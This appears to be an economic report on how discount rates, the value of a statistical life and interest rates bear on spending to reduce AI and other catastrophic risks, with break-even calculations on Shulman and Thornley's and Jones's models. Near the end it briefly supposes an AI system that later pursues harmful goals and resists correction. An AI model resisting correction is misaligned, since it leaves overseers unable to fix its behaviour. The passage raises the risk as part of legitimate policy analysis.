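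The effects of delay and duration multiply. If the loss begins ten years from now, the 40-year total is 38.8 at a 0.1% discount rate and 6.8 at 7%, so the gap widens from a factor of 3 to nearly 6. For an endless loss, it widens from a factor of 70 to 136. Considering only a near catastrophe and counting only people alive today therefore removes most of the disagreement, but a good deal remains by this measure.

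Using the value of a statistical life (VSL) further reduces the effect of the discount rate. When people say what they would pay to avoid a small risk of death, they already weigh all the years they would lose, including any preference for earlier years over later ones. A $10 million VSL therefore covers the rest of a person's life. The government then discounts only for the time until the death would have happened, and the gap at ten years returns to the factor of 1.7 in the first table. This also avoids part of the ethical dispute over δ, since even Stern's side accepted that people may prefer to have good things sooner in their own lives.

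People who count future lives, or who prefer a lower discount rate, can still use a result at 7% as a lower bound. That is enough to show that governments should fund a particular programme, but not how much they should spend in total. Someone who discounts an endless future at 0.1% would keep paying for further reductions in risk long after someone who discounts at 7% had stopped, however near the risk is.

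### Extinction risk as a part of δ

Stern's δ of 0.1% is an extinction hazard, a guess at the chance that humanity ends in a given year if it has survived until then. If AI makes that chance much larger, δ should rise.

Suppose that the risk of extinction over the next decade is 10%, and that it is the same in each year. The yearly hazard is then the x for which

1 − (1 − x)^10 = 10%

which gives x = 1.05%, about ten times Stern's figure. The result depends heavily on the period. Ord's 10% for AI covers a whole century, which works out at about 0.1% a year, as much as Stern allowed for everything.

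The effect of a higher hazard also depends on how long it lasts. In the example of one unit a year forever, a hazard of 0.1% gives a total of 1,000. A permanent hazard of 1.05% reduces the total to about 95. But if the hazard is 1.05% for ten years and 0.1% afterwards, the total is about 910, because humanity faces a 10% risk over the decade and, if it survives, returns to its former prospects. An analyst who expects a dangerous decade should therefore not apply its hazard to the next thousand years. Shulman and Thornley make the simpler assumption that risk is constant when they convert the risk from AI, pandemics and nuclear war over a century into the risk over a decade, and they warn that the most dangerous period for AI may be more than ten years away.

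The adjustment is legitimate for most policies. A sea wall that protects a city in 2100 is worth less if there may be no city by then. The builders can't change the risk from AI, so they have to scale down the benefit to account for it.

Evaluating a policy that lowers the hazard in the same way as the sea wall leads to absurd results. Suppose extinction in ten years is certain unless a government pays for a programme that is sure to prevent it. An analyst who discounts using the existing hazard will give no weight to anything after the tenth year, because nobody is expected to be alive. The programme's benefits all come after that year, so the certainty of extinction without the programme leads the analyst to conclude that it is worthless.

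The error is less obvious when the risk is smaller. Suppose there is a 10% chance of extinction at the end of the decade and a programme would cut it to 9%. The benefit is 1% of the value of everything that would follow. It comes entirely from futures in which humanity survives but would otherwise have died out at that point, and multiplying by 1% already accounts for how unlikely those futures are. An analyst would therefore be wrong to take a further tenth off because humanity has only a 90% chance of being there to enjoy the benefit.

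The sound method is to calculate expected wellbeing with and without the programme, using the survival chances for each case, and subtract. In Leigh's formula, this means changing S_t and leaving δ alone. Stern's definition is consistent with this, since it includes only causes of extinction outside the policy under study.

Other dangers still count, because preventing an AI disaster in 2035 does less good if a pandemic would have ended humanity in 2040. Leigh cites Ord's estimate of a 1-in-6 chance of extinction from all causes over the next century. Subtracting Ord's 10% for AI leaves about 7%, or 0.08% a year. An analyst who accepted these estimates would therefore discount the benefits of AI safety for extinction risk at slightly less than Stern's rate, but would use a higher rate for sea walls.

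A count that includes only living people must also allow for ordinary deaths. Shulman and Thornley project that 6.45% of Americans now alive will die of other causes within ten years, and a safety programme can't save them from a catastrophe that comes later. Over the first decade, this works like an additional discount of about 0.7% a year. The allowance grows as the group ages, and after a century almost everyone in it would have died.

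### Rapid growth and the value of a life

AI could also change the discount rate by making people richer, since faster growth raises the ηg term in the Ramsey rule. This could change the rate much more than any adjustment to δ. Suppose AI raises growth in consumption per person to 10% a year, far above the 1.3% that Stern expected. Even a ten-year wait would then matter a great deal. With Stern's δ of 0.1% and η of 1, the discount rate is 10.1%, and $1 million in ten years is worth $382,000 today. With η of 2, the rate is 20.1% and the present value is $160,000.

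This is the right way to treat a benefit that comes as a fixed sum of money, such as a repaired bridge. Saving lives is different, because as people grow richer they will pay more to avoid the same risk of death. Suppose the VSL is $10 million today. After ten years of 10% growth, incomes are 2.6 times as high. If the VSL rises in proportion, it reaches $25.9 million, and discounting that at 10.1% a year gives $9.9 million, so growth has almost no effect on the result.

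The two effects have the same source. The VSL measures a life against the wellbeing that an extra dollar would bring. As people grow richer, the extra dollar brings less, so it takes more dollars to match the same life. That decline is also what the ηg term in the discount rate represents. If ε is the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1%, the discount rate that effectively applies to lives is roughly

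δ + (η − ε)g

Growth cancels out when ε equals η, leaving only δ, but fast growth magnifies any difference between the two. With an η of 2 and an ε of 1, the life in the example is worth only $4.2 million today. Economic theory supports a high ε here, because being richer shouldn't reduce the wellbeing a life contains, but nobody has measured ε at growth rates like these.

British practice already includes a version of this offset. The old Green Book discounted health benefits at 1.5% instead of 3.5%, arguing that the 2% a year for rising wealth was irrelevant to health. Freeman and Groom prefer to use the same discount rate for everything and let the money value of health rise each year. They say a rise of about 2% a year would not materially change the old results, and they call for a proper estimate of how the value of health changes with income. Shulman and Thornley, by contrast, hold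 the VSL constant for the decade. If it rose by 2% a year, their $646 billion would become about $790 billion.

AI might also lower the rate. People who fear a disaster they would survive, such as a deep slump, have a reason to save for it, and more saving pushes interest rates down. Freeman and Groom subtract half a percentage point from the British risk-free rate for this reason. A danger of extinction has the opposite effect, because there is no point in saving for a time when nobody will be alive. An analyst adjusting the discount rate for "AI risk" therefore has to specify which kind of risk, since that determines whether the rate goes up or down.

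### What interest rates reveal about expectations

If investors expected AI to bring either explosive growth or extinction, long-term real interest rates should already be higher. People who expect to be either far richer or dead in 20 years have little reason to save now. They would want to spend and borrow more, which would push rates up. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish made this argument in a 2023 essay, concluding from the low rates of the time that markets did not expect transformative AI, whether safe or disastrous, within 30 years. Their later working paper, *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, adds evidence from inflation-linked bonds and from surveys in many countries that higher expected growth goes with higher long-term real rates.

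If investors think there is a probability p that extinction will make their money useless before a bond matures in T years, the bond's yearly yield has to be higher by about −ln(1 − p) ÷ T. A 10% risk of extinction within ten years adds 1.05 percentage points to the ten-year yield, the same number as the hazard calculated above. A 50% risk within 30 years adds 2.3 points to the thirty-year yield. Explosive growth has nearly the same effect, since a fixed sum of money would matter very little to people who had become immensely rich.

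Recent rates show no sign of such expectations. Freeman and Groom report that in June 2026 British government bonds paid 1.7% above inflation over ten years and 2.2% over thirty. Vought's memorandum gives the American government's forecasts for 2026 as 1.6% and 2.0%. Freeman and Groom get a similar rate, 1.875%, from a Ramsey rule that assumes growth of 1.5% a year and no transformation by AI.

This is fairly good evidence that investors as a group do not expect a transformation soon, but much weaker evidence against a 10% risk of extinction. An effect of one percentage point is hard to detect when nobody knows within a point what the rate would be without AI, and central bank purchases have moved bond yields for reasons unrelated to technology. Investors may also be wrong. Someone who foresees a catastrophe can profit only modestly, by borrowing and spending before it comes, so investors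 have less incentive to correct this mistake than an ordinary mispricing.

The argument does expose an inconsistency in some calculations. An analyst who takes a 2% discount rate from the bond market and a 10% extinction risk from AI researchers is combining the beliefs of two groups that seem to disagree. For a sea wall or a railway, the analyst can correct this by adding about one percentage point to the rate over the dangerous decade, which reduces the value of a benefit at the end of the decade by a tenth. For a programme that reduces the AI risk itself, the analyst should keep the market rate, because adding the point would discount the programme for the danger it is meant to remove.

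## A cost-benefit test that counts only people now alive

Discounting at 7% for ten years removes about half the value of preventing a catastrophe. Whether the remaining half justifies the expense depends on what prevention costs and how well it works. Shulman and Thornley work through one example, their proposal that the US government spend up to $400 billion over ten years on measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. The plan relies only on spending, none of which pays for delaying AI. When choosing numbers, they generally pick ones that make the programme look worse.

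| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in risk | The programme lowers the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points | 1 in 1,000 |
| Cut in each American's risk of death | The catastrophe kills at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people, and everyone is equally exposed (5/9) | 0.055 points |
| Expected American lives saved | 330 million Americans | 181,500 |
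| Value before discounting | $7 million per life, the lowest official VSL | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after discounting | 7% a year, with the whole benefit arriving after ten years | $646 billion |
| Value to Americans alive in 2025 | They would gain 80% of the years of life saved | $517 billion |

The last figure excludes foreigners and anyone born after 2025, and it still exceeds the cost by $117 billion. Counting years of life also gives a low estimate of the share of the benefit that goes to people now alive, because newborn children have the most years to lose. The VSL is a price per death rather than per year of life. About 94% of Americans now alive will survive other causes of death until 2035, so counting deaths would put the benefit to them at about $604 billion.

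Shulman and Thornley think the programme would probably do much better than this. At the Department of Transportation's main VSL of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, cutting risk by 0.5 percentage points would bring all Americans a total benefit of about $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost. The larger cut in risk multiplies the benefit by 5, the higher VSL by 1.7 and the lower discount rate by only 1.5.

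Both versions leave out some benefits. The same measures would also make smaller disasters less likely and protect people in other countries, whose governments might agree to share the cost. On the low figures, a $1 trillion project that cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone, but a group of countries could find it worthwhile.

### How wrong the assumptions could be

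Shulman and Thornley do not calculate how far their assumptions could move before the programme failed. The break-even values below are new arithmetic on their figures. Before discounting, the low-case benefit is 3.18 times the cost, so the break-even discount rate is the r for which

(1 + r)^10 = 3.18

which gives 12.2%. The other rows each change one assumption and keep the rest of the low case.

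| Assumption | Low case | Break-even, all Americans | Break-even, only those alive in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount rate | 7% | 12.2% | 9.8% |
| Cut in catastrophe risk | 0.1 points | 0.062 points | 0.077 points |
| VSL | $7 million | $4.3 million | $5.4 million |
| Cost | $400 billion | $646 billion | $517 billion |

Even when only people now alive count, the programme passes the cost-benefit test at the discount rates Stern's critics wanted and at the highest official American rate. In the more favourable case, it would pass at any discount rate up to 39%.

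The estimated cut in risk is a more serious weakness. If the true figure is a quarter lower than 0.1 percentage points, the low case fails for people now alive. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that they lack room to defend the figure fully. They ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds that differ from ours only in the ways our evidence leaves open, and claim the programme would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one world in every thousand. This clarifies the claim but is not evidence for it.

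We can judge whether the cut is plausible partly by comparing it with the total risk. Shulman and Thornley use published estimates, mostly Ord's, to put the chance of a global catastrophe from AI, engineered pandemics or nuclear war at about 1.85% over the decade. That would give the average American a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. A cut of 0.1 percentage points would remove about a twentieth of the catastrophe risk, which seems a modest effect to expect from $400 billion. Their preferred figure of 0.5 points would remove more than a quarter, which is a much stronger claim.

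The result also depends on using a VSL at all. Health economists often value treatments by the years of healthy life they add. Shulman and Thornley find that valuing each year at $100,000 gives the programme a benefit of $412 billion, barely more than its cost. At $50,000, a threshold that American analysts often cite, the benefit would be half that, so the programme as a whole would fail the test. Shulman and Thornley reply that the $50,000 threshold has no principled basis and that nobody has updated it for inflation or growth since the mid-1990s. They also think many of the individual measures would pass even at $50,000.

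### How near is near enough

The low case assumes that the benefit arrives after ten years, but the catastrophe the programme might prevent could lie further off. The next table, also calculated for this report, shows the longest wait at which the programme breaks even if the government still pays $400 billion now for a 0.1-point cut in risk.

| Discount rate | Counting all Americans alive at the time | Counting only Americans alive today |
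|---|---|---|
| 7% | 17 years | about 12 years |
| 3% | 39 years | about 20 years |
| 1.4% | 83 years | about 26 years |
| 0% | no limit | about 35 years |

The middle column keeps the population and the VSL constant and changes only the discounting. The last column also needs an estimate of how much of the benefit would still go to people alive today. A simple model is enough for this. It assumes a population of constant size, with equal numbers at every age, in which everyone dies at 80. After t years, people alive today have a share (1 − t/80)² of the population's remaining years of life. That share is 77% after ten years, close to the 80% that Shulman and Thornley get from real population data, and 25% after 40 years.

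When everyone alive at the time counts, the choice between a 7% discount rate and Stern's 1.4% moves the limit by 66 years. When only people alive today count, it moves the limit by about 14, because most of them have died or grown old before the lower rate can make much difference. Counting only people alive today also makes the case for acting against later dangers much weaker. Even a government that did not discount at all would have to reject the programme if the danger were more than about 35 years away.

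On the low figures, the programme passes the test for a catastrophe in the 2030s at any official discount rate, and for one in the mid-2040s at 3% or less. It doesn't pass for one in 2070, the end of the period Carlsmith's estimate covers. On the favourable assumptions about the VSL and the cut in risk, the programme passes, counting only people alive today, for a catastrophe up to about 33 years away at 7% and 48 years away at 3%.

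These limits assume that the government spends the money now, whenever the danger is expected. If it expected a catastrophe in 2060, it could postpone most of the spending, and discounting would then shrink the cost as well as the benefit. The limits matter most for work that has to start long before anyone can use the results, such as basic research.

### The AI part of the programme

Very little of the $400 billion would go to AI. Shulman and Thornley add up the following costs for the decade:

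| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Pandemic measures from the Biden administration's 2023 budget, extended to ten years | $176.4 billion |
| A network to watch waterways and wastewater for new pathogens | $122.4 billion |
| A larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Measures against nuclear war | up to $10 billion |
| AI safety and governance | up to $10 billion |

The total is about $320 billion, which they round up generously. About 94% is for biological threats and 3% is for AI. The AI money would fund research on how to make powerful systems do what people intend, how those systems work internally, and what rules and institutions should govern their development.

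The biological measures may pass the cost-benefit test without the argument about global catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of another pandemic that bad by 0.2 percentage points would be worth 0.002 × $16 trillion, or $32 billion a year, and the measures cost about $30 billion a year. Pandemics on that scale have happened about once a century, so the measures would have to prevent one in five of them to achieve that reduction. The margin is thin, but the $16 trillion estimate may be too low, because it was based on 625,000 American deaths and the confirmed toll later passed 1.2 million.

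If pandemic defences alone can justify 94% of the spending, the programme could pass the test even if the AI research achieved nothing. A pass is therefore not good evidence that the AI spending is justified, and that spending needs to be tested separately.

In the low case, a cut of 0.1 points is worth $646 billion. An outlay of $10 billion therefore breaks even at a cut of

0.001 × 10 ÷ 646 = 0.0000155

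or about 1 in 65,000. If only Americans alive in 2025 count, the research has to lower the risk by about 1 in 52,000. Either threshold is very low. The spending comes to about $30 per American over the decade, and it would pass even at $50,000 per year of healthy life if the research lowered the risk by about 1 in 21,000.

The share of the risk that the research must remove depends on how large the risk is. At Ord's estimate, which comes to about 1% per decade, the research would have to remove only about 1/700 of it. If the chance of an AI catastrophe this decade is 1 in 10,000, the research would have to remove about 15% of the risk, which is a lot to expect from $10 billion. If the chance is below 1 in 65,000, even removing all of the risk would not be enough.

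The discount rate has little influence here. With no discounting, the threshold would be about 1 in 127,000 instead of 1 in 65,000, a factor of two. Informed people could easily disagree by a factor of a hundred about how much a given amount of research improves safety. Some research could even do harm, for example if methods for controlling AI systems also made them useful enough to deploy sooner. The case for the AI spending is strong because the required effect is so small, but nobody has measured the actual effect.

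Passing the test at $10 billion is also weak evidence that a larger budget would pass. At $100 billion, the research would have to lower the risk by 1 in 6,500, and the first $10 billion would presumably have gone to the most promising projects.

### Does the VSL fit a risk that everyone shares?

Economists derive the VSL mainly from small, separate risks, such as a worker's chance of dying in a workplace accident. Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, was one of the first to apply it to the end of civilization, in *Catastrophe* (2004). AI played almost no part in that analysis, because Posner thought superintelligent machines would need decades of further scientific progress.

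In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Posner notes that most studies of the value of a statistical life (VSL) cover risks between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, and warns that their results may not hold for much smaller risks.

Posner's solution was to divide the value of a life by about 100 whenever the chance of death was below one in a million. Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, a review of the book, rejects this adjustment as arbitrary. People ignore some tiny risks, but they tend to overestimate others, especially unfamiliar or dreaded ones. The adjustment also values the loss of a quarter of humanity at five times the loss of all of it. Posner prices an asteroid strike that kills everyone at $600 trillion: 6 billion deaths, doubled to allow for future lives, at $50,000 each. A smaller strike that kills 1.5 billion people has an annual probability above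 one in a million, so Posner values those lives at $2 million each, for a total of $3 quadrillion.

Posner's warning about small risks still applies to part of the AI case. Shulman and Thornley's whole programme lowers each American's risk of death by about 1 in 1,800 over the decade, or 1 in 18,000 a year, which is within the range that economists have studied. The AI research alone would break even if it lowered that risk by about 1 in 1.2 million a year. That is below the studied range, so applying a VSL of $7 million to it is an extrapolation, although no evidence suggests that the true value is lower.

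Posner also uses the VSL to infer probabilities from budgets. He divides a government's yearly spending on a danger by the loss the danger would cause, which gives the yearly probability at which the spending equals the expected loss. If scientists think the danger is much more likely than that, he concludes that the government should spend more. Parson objects that this ignores whether the spending works. If no available measure can lower a risk, the right budget for lowering it is zero, however large the risk is. Shulman and Thornley avoid this error by valuing the change in risk instead of the risk itself, but they have to guess how large the change would be.

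#### Large reductions in risk

People have limited money to spend on safety, so they will pay less per unit of risk when the reduction is large. *Valuing mortality risk in the time of COVID-19* (Hammitt, 2020) calculates this effect for a person with $60,000 to spend and a VSL of $10 million. The average value falls to $9.9 million for a risk reduction of 1 in 10,000, $9.2 million for 1 in 1,000 and $4.9 million for 1 in 100. These figures assume that the VSL is proportional to wealth.

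The same formula lowers the value of a life by about 5% in Shulman and Thornley's low case and by about 20% in their 0.5-point case. Neither reduction comes close to reversing the result. The formula also assumes that people pay within a single year, whereas the programme would spread its cost over ten.

The value of a statistical life would be a poor guide to the value of eliminating a 1% risk. On Hammitt's figures, a person with an annual income of $60,000 would pay $48,600 of it in one year. Hammitt finds this implausible because American households with similar incomes spend about a third of their budgets on housing alone.

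Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, raise the same problem for a whole country. Multiplying $7 million by 330 million Americans gives $2.3 quadrillion. They warn that such a total can easily exceed the present value of everything a country will produce over the next 40 years, so its people could never pay it. They also cite a study in which people's VSL was $8.4 million but they would pay only $447,000 to escape certain death.

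Martin and Pindyck nevertheless use the VSL to value protection from pandemics, because even a severe pandemic gives each person only a small chance of dying. The same reasoning justifies using the VSL for a programme that costs each American about $1,200 over a decade and lowers a risk of around 1%, but not for a calculation that treats an AI catastrophe as certain and multiplies the VSL by the entire population.

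#### Deaths that come all at once

For the person deciding how much to pay, a 1-in-1,800 chance of death is equally dangerous whether or not everyone else would die too. But a shared catastrophe may be worse for that person in other ways, and the standard formula for the VSL shows one of them:

VSL = (u(w) − v(w)) ÷ ((1 − p) × u′(w) + p × v′(w))

Here w is the person's wealth, p is the chance of dying, u is the wellbeing that the wealth provides if the person lives, and v is the wellbeing it provides if the person dies. The terms u′ and v′ are the extra wellbeing from one more dollar in each case. Wealth has some value after an ordinary death because it passes to heirs. Extinction leaves no heirs, which lowers v and so raises the VSL. A figure drawn from workplace accidents is therefore probably too low for extinction. The correction would be smaller for a catastrophe that left billions of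 survivors.

Hammitt thinks that people may also pay more to avoid risks that are dreaded, uncertain or catastrophic, but finds only weak evidence of how much more. Shulman and Thornley note that the US Environmental Protection Agency and the British Treasury have recommended placing a higher value on preventing deaths from cancer than deaths from accidents, because cancer is usually a worse way to die. They suggest the same for deaths from nuclear winter and engineered diseases. An AI catastrophe might deserve a similar premium, depending on how it killed people.

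#### Several catastrophes at once

A government that values each life correctly can still go wrong by judging each danger separately. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) gives an example with two disasters, each certain to halve future consumption unless society prevents it. With η = 2 and no discounting, people would give up 40% of their consumption, now and later, to prevent either one while the other still threatens. Preventing each costs 35%, so each project passes its own cost-benefit test. Yet society does best by preventing only one, because paying for the first makes people poorer, and they would then give up only 33% of what they have left to prevent the second.

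The interaction can also strengthen the case for prevention. People would give up 33% to prevent one of the disasters if it were the only threat, but 40% if the other threat remained. The second disaster would leave them poorer, so each unit of consumption saved from the first would matter more to them.

These effects are large only when the projects take a large share of national income. Shulman and Thornley's programme would cost $40 billion a year, less than 0.2% of US GDP in 2020, and the AI research would cost $1 billion a year. At this scale, Martin and Pindyck accept the ordinary rule that a project is worthwhile if its benefits exceed its costs. The rule becomes unreliable for a policy that takes several percent of national income every year, especially if the government is also paying to prevent other disasters.

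## How much a self-interested generation would spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on safety makes sense in most of the cases he tries, even if people now alive care only about themselves. Jones estimates how large the safety budget should be, rather than whether one programme of a fixed size is worth its cost, as Shulman and Thornley do. His model can handle very large budgets because it accounts for people becoming poorer as they spend more.

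This conclusion depends little on the discount rate but heavily on how the model counts costs. Jones appears to count the cost of only one year of safety spending but the effects of ten years of spending.

### The model

One representative person faces a single risk of extinction, which comes at the end of a dangerous period lasting T years. Until then the person divides income y between consumption c and safety spending x, which lowers the extinction risk p(x). If humanity survives, the person enjoys the rest of a normal life, worth V. The person chooses x to maximize

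u(c) + (1 − p(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y

Here β is the discount for waiting. Jones uses 1% a year, so over ten years β is 0.99^10, or about 0.90. This 1% corresponds to δ in the Ramsey rule because it discounts later wellbeing rather than later money. V covers only the person's own remaining years, so it gives no weight to future generations.

The best budget satisfies

u′(c) = −p′(x) × β × V

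The left side is the wellbeing the person gives up by moving one more dollar from consumption to safety. The right side is the fall in extinction risk the dollar buys, multiplied by the discounted value of the life it protects. As long as the right side is larger, the person should spend more on safety.

Jones assumes that spending lowers the risk along a curve that gradually flattens:

p(x) = p₀ × (1 − φ + φ × e^(−kx))

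The risk is p₀ without any spending, and φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove. In the baseline, p₀ is 1%, φ is one half and T is ten years. To set k, Jones guesses that spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk, which lowers the total risk from 1% to 0.75%, as he says in his conference slides.

Jones starts from a value of a statistical life of $10 million, about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. He considers a 40-year-old with 40 years left to live, who will have only 30 left when the danger arrives, so he scales the 180 down to 135. Discounting reduces it to about 122. He sets η at 2.

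### Jones's results

With these numbers, the best budget is 15.8% of GDP in each of the ten years, and it lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The table shows what happens when Jones changes one assumption at a time.

| Change from the baseline | Best budget, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP eliminates only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 |
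| VSL of $5 million | 8.3 |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9 |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2 |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5 |

In the last row, the future generation is as large as the present one, and Jones values each future life twice as much as the remaining life of a 40-year-old.

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn assumptions, including a risk from 0% to 2%. The budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. When the risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs with a budget of zero fell to 13%.

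A budget of zero is best when even the first dollar costs more wellbeing than it protects. Jones reduces this to a simple approximate condition:

ξ × T × WTP < 1

ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, and WTP is what people would pay to be rid of all the removable risk, measured in years of income. In the baseline WTP is about 0.6, so the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, and spending pays. If the risk, the removable share or the effectiveness of spending were five times smaller, the left side would fall to 0.6 and the best budget would be zero.

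### Ten years of spending at the price of one

This condition includes T because a yearly budget has ten times the effect if it continues for ten years. But it also costs ten times as much, and Jones counts only one year of that cost, because u(c) represents a single year of consumption.

The resulting budget contradicts Jones's own estimate of what safety is worth. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years adds up to 1.58 years of GDP. That would eliminate two-thirds of the removable risk, but eliminating all of it is worth only about 0.6 years of GDP. Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP, about $86,000 per American, would cut the risk by 0.25 percentage points. At a VSL of $10 million, that cut is worth $25,000 per person.

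Counting the cost of all ten years and discounting each year's payment at 1% reduces the best budget in the baseline to zero. This and the other corrected figures are new calculations with Jones's equations. Spending anything is worthwhile only if the initial risk is above about 2.3%, or if spending a year's GDP would eliminate at least 79% of the removable risk instead of half. By a rough estimate, the best budget would be zero in four-fifths of the random runs, instead of a third.

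At a 5% risk, the median answer to some of the survey questions Jones cites, the corrected budget is 8.8% of GDP a year. At a 1% risk, it becomes positive again, at about 5.4%, if people also value one future generation, as in Jones's example. So under the baseline assumptions, concern for future people justifies the spending but self-interest alone does not, which is the opposite of what Jones set out to show.

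The correction does not show that current budgets are large enough. Jones's guess about how much small budgets would achieve is very pessimistic. Shulman and Thornley assume that $400 billion would lower the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, while on Jones's curve the same amount would lower the extinction risk by less than 0.005 points. Neither figure comes from evidence, and they differ by a factor of more than 20.

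Asking what a modest budget would have to achieve is therefore more informative. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls $100 billion a year, about a third of 1% of American GDP, easy to justify. Over a decade that comes to $1 trillion, or about $2,900 per American. With Jones's VSL, adjusted for age and discounted at 1%, the money is well spent if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 1 in 2,300, which is about 4% of a 1% risk. A reduction of that size is not outlandish, but it is about four times what Jones's own curve implies.

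Actual spending is far lower. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprint of a 2025 *New York Times* article, cites an estimate of a little over $100 million worldwide in the previous year. Raising this a thousandfold might not raise safety in proportion. A commenter on *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms*, an Effective Altruism Forum post discussing Jones's paper, asks how much risk reduction a dollar buys. They point out that many people who work on AI risk accuse one another of making it worse, and worry about what a sudden $100 billion a year would do.

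### Changing only the discount rate

Jones always discounts at 1%, so he does not show how much the rate matters. The next table, also a new calculation, varies only the yearly discount rate. The first column of results uses Jones's equation unchanged. The second also discounts the years of life after the danger has passed. The third counts the cost of all ten years of spending and assumes a 5% risk, because every entry would be zero at a 1% risk.

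| Yearly discount | Jones's equation, 1% risk | Later years of life discounted too, 1% risk | All ten years charged, 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 16.8% of GDP | 18.2% | 9.3% |
| 1% | 15.8% | 15.8% | 8.8% |
| 3% | 13.6% | 10.8% | 7.5% |
| 7% | 9.1% | 1.1% | 4.8% |

When Nordhaus lowered δ from 3% to 0.1%, the carbon price in his model rose about ninefold. The same change raises the budget in Jones's equation by less than a quarter. A carbon price measures the value of one more unit of mitigation, so the closest comparison is the value of one more unit of risk reduction, which rises by 34%. The change matters more in Nordhaus's model because it counts damage over several centuries, while Jones's person waits ten years and then has 30 years left to live.

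Jones's equation keeps the VSL at 135 years of consumption whatever the discount rate, even though a life is worth less to someone who heavily discounts its later years. The second column instead fixes the value of each year of life, so that the total matches Jones's at a 1% rate. The rate then matters more, and at 7% the budget almost disappears. Keeping the VSL fixed is still the better choice for a government, because the VSL already includes people's own discounting of their later years. The second column would suit an analyst who wanted to override that discounting. Even in that column, lowering the rate from 3% to 0.1% raises the budget by only about 70%.

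With all ten years charged, the budget at a 7% discount rate is about half the budget at 0.1%. The discount rate also has a modest effect on whether to spend at all. The smallest risk that justifies any spending is 2.1% at a discount rate of 0.1%, 2.5% at 3% and 3.3% at 7%. Estimates of the risk vary far more, and so do guesses about what safety spending can achieve.

### A planner who counts the whole future

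*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) studies a planner who maximizes human wellbeing over all future time. The planner knows that AI could take over economic decisions, raise growth to as much as 40% a year and possibly wipe out humanity, either at once or much later. The paper calculates what share of consumption people would give up every year, forever, to remove the danger. With growth of 30% and η = 1, the shares are as follows.

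| δ | To prevent certain extinction in 100 years | To remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | almost 100% | 98% |
| 3% | 92% | 87% |
| 5% | 27% | 81% |

At a 5% discount rate, people would pay three times as much to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction as to avoid certain extinction in the distant future. The discount rate matters much less for the immediate danger, though it still has some effect because the loss would last forever.

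The very high percentages come from two assumptions. With η = 1, the share people would pay to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction is

1 − e^(−0.1 × (ln C₀ + g/δ))

C₀ is today's consumption as a multiple of the level at which life has no value, and g is growth after AI takes over. At a growth rate of 30% and a δ of 3%, g/δ is 10, so growth accounts for about half of the total in the inner brackets. The other half is ln C₀, which Growiec and Prettner's results imply is about 10.8. That makes today's consumption some 47,000 times the level at which life has no value. For someone who consumes $47,000 a year, that level would be $1 a year. Even a multiple of 100 would only lower the 87% to 77%.

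Their other main result is much more sensitive to C₀. With η = 1.5, δ at 3% and growth of 30%, they find that the planner should accept AI only if the risk of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. At that η, wellbeing has an upper limit, and a person consuming 47,000 times the minimum already enjoys more than 99% of it, so even explosive growth can add almost nothing. If today's consumption were instead 100 times the minimum, the planner could accept a risk of about 6% under the same formula.

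Growiec and Prettner conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". Their numbers measure how much the danger matters to the planner, but their model has no counterpart to Jones's curve, so it cannot be used to estimate how much safety a given budget would provide. The numbers also don't support the argument from self-interest, because most of the people their planner protects have not been born. They are more useful for questioning Jones's assumption that the danger comes only once. An AI system that is safe at first may pursue goals that later turn out to be harmful, and it may resist correction, in which case ten years of spending would not be enough.

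### What governments have paid to avoid other disasters

Jones supports his large numbers by comparing AI risk to Covid-19. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back their activity in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large, so Jones suggests a similar effort could be worthwhile. In an earlier paper, he and two co-authors calculated that Americans would have been willing to give up 28% of a year's GDP to avoid a pandemic that killed 0.44% of them.

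The comparison shows that rich countries will accept large losses to protect lives, but it is weak evidence for the right budget for AI. Jones does not think the 4% loss was optimal. The loss also occurred over a short period, whereas the spending in his model continues every year for a decade. The comparison also leaves out how many deaths the loss prevented, which is the error Parson found in Posner's use of budgets. Jones acknowledges in the 2026 slides that the quick version of his argument omits effectiveness.

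In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on the paper, Chevalier (2025) adds that people who stayed home during the pandemic mainly protected themselves, and that governments could give vaccines to their own citizens first. By contrast, a country that prevents human extinction protects everyone, including countries that paid nothing. Willingness to pay to save some American lives may therefore be a poor guide to willingness to pay for everyone's safety.

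Chevalier prefers a comparison with asteroids. By her estimate, the United States has spent at most $3 billion on planetary defence and has roughly halved the risk, which lowers the chance of a strike fatal to the country, or to a large part of it, by about 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years. With 340 million people, that works out at

$3 billion ÷ (0.000012 × 340 million) = about $0.75 million per life

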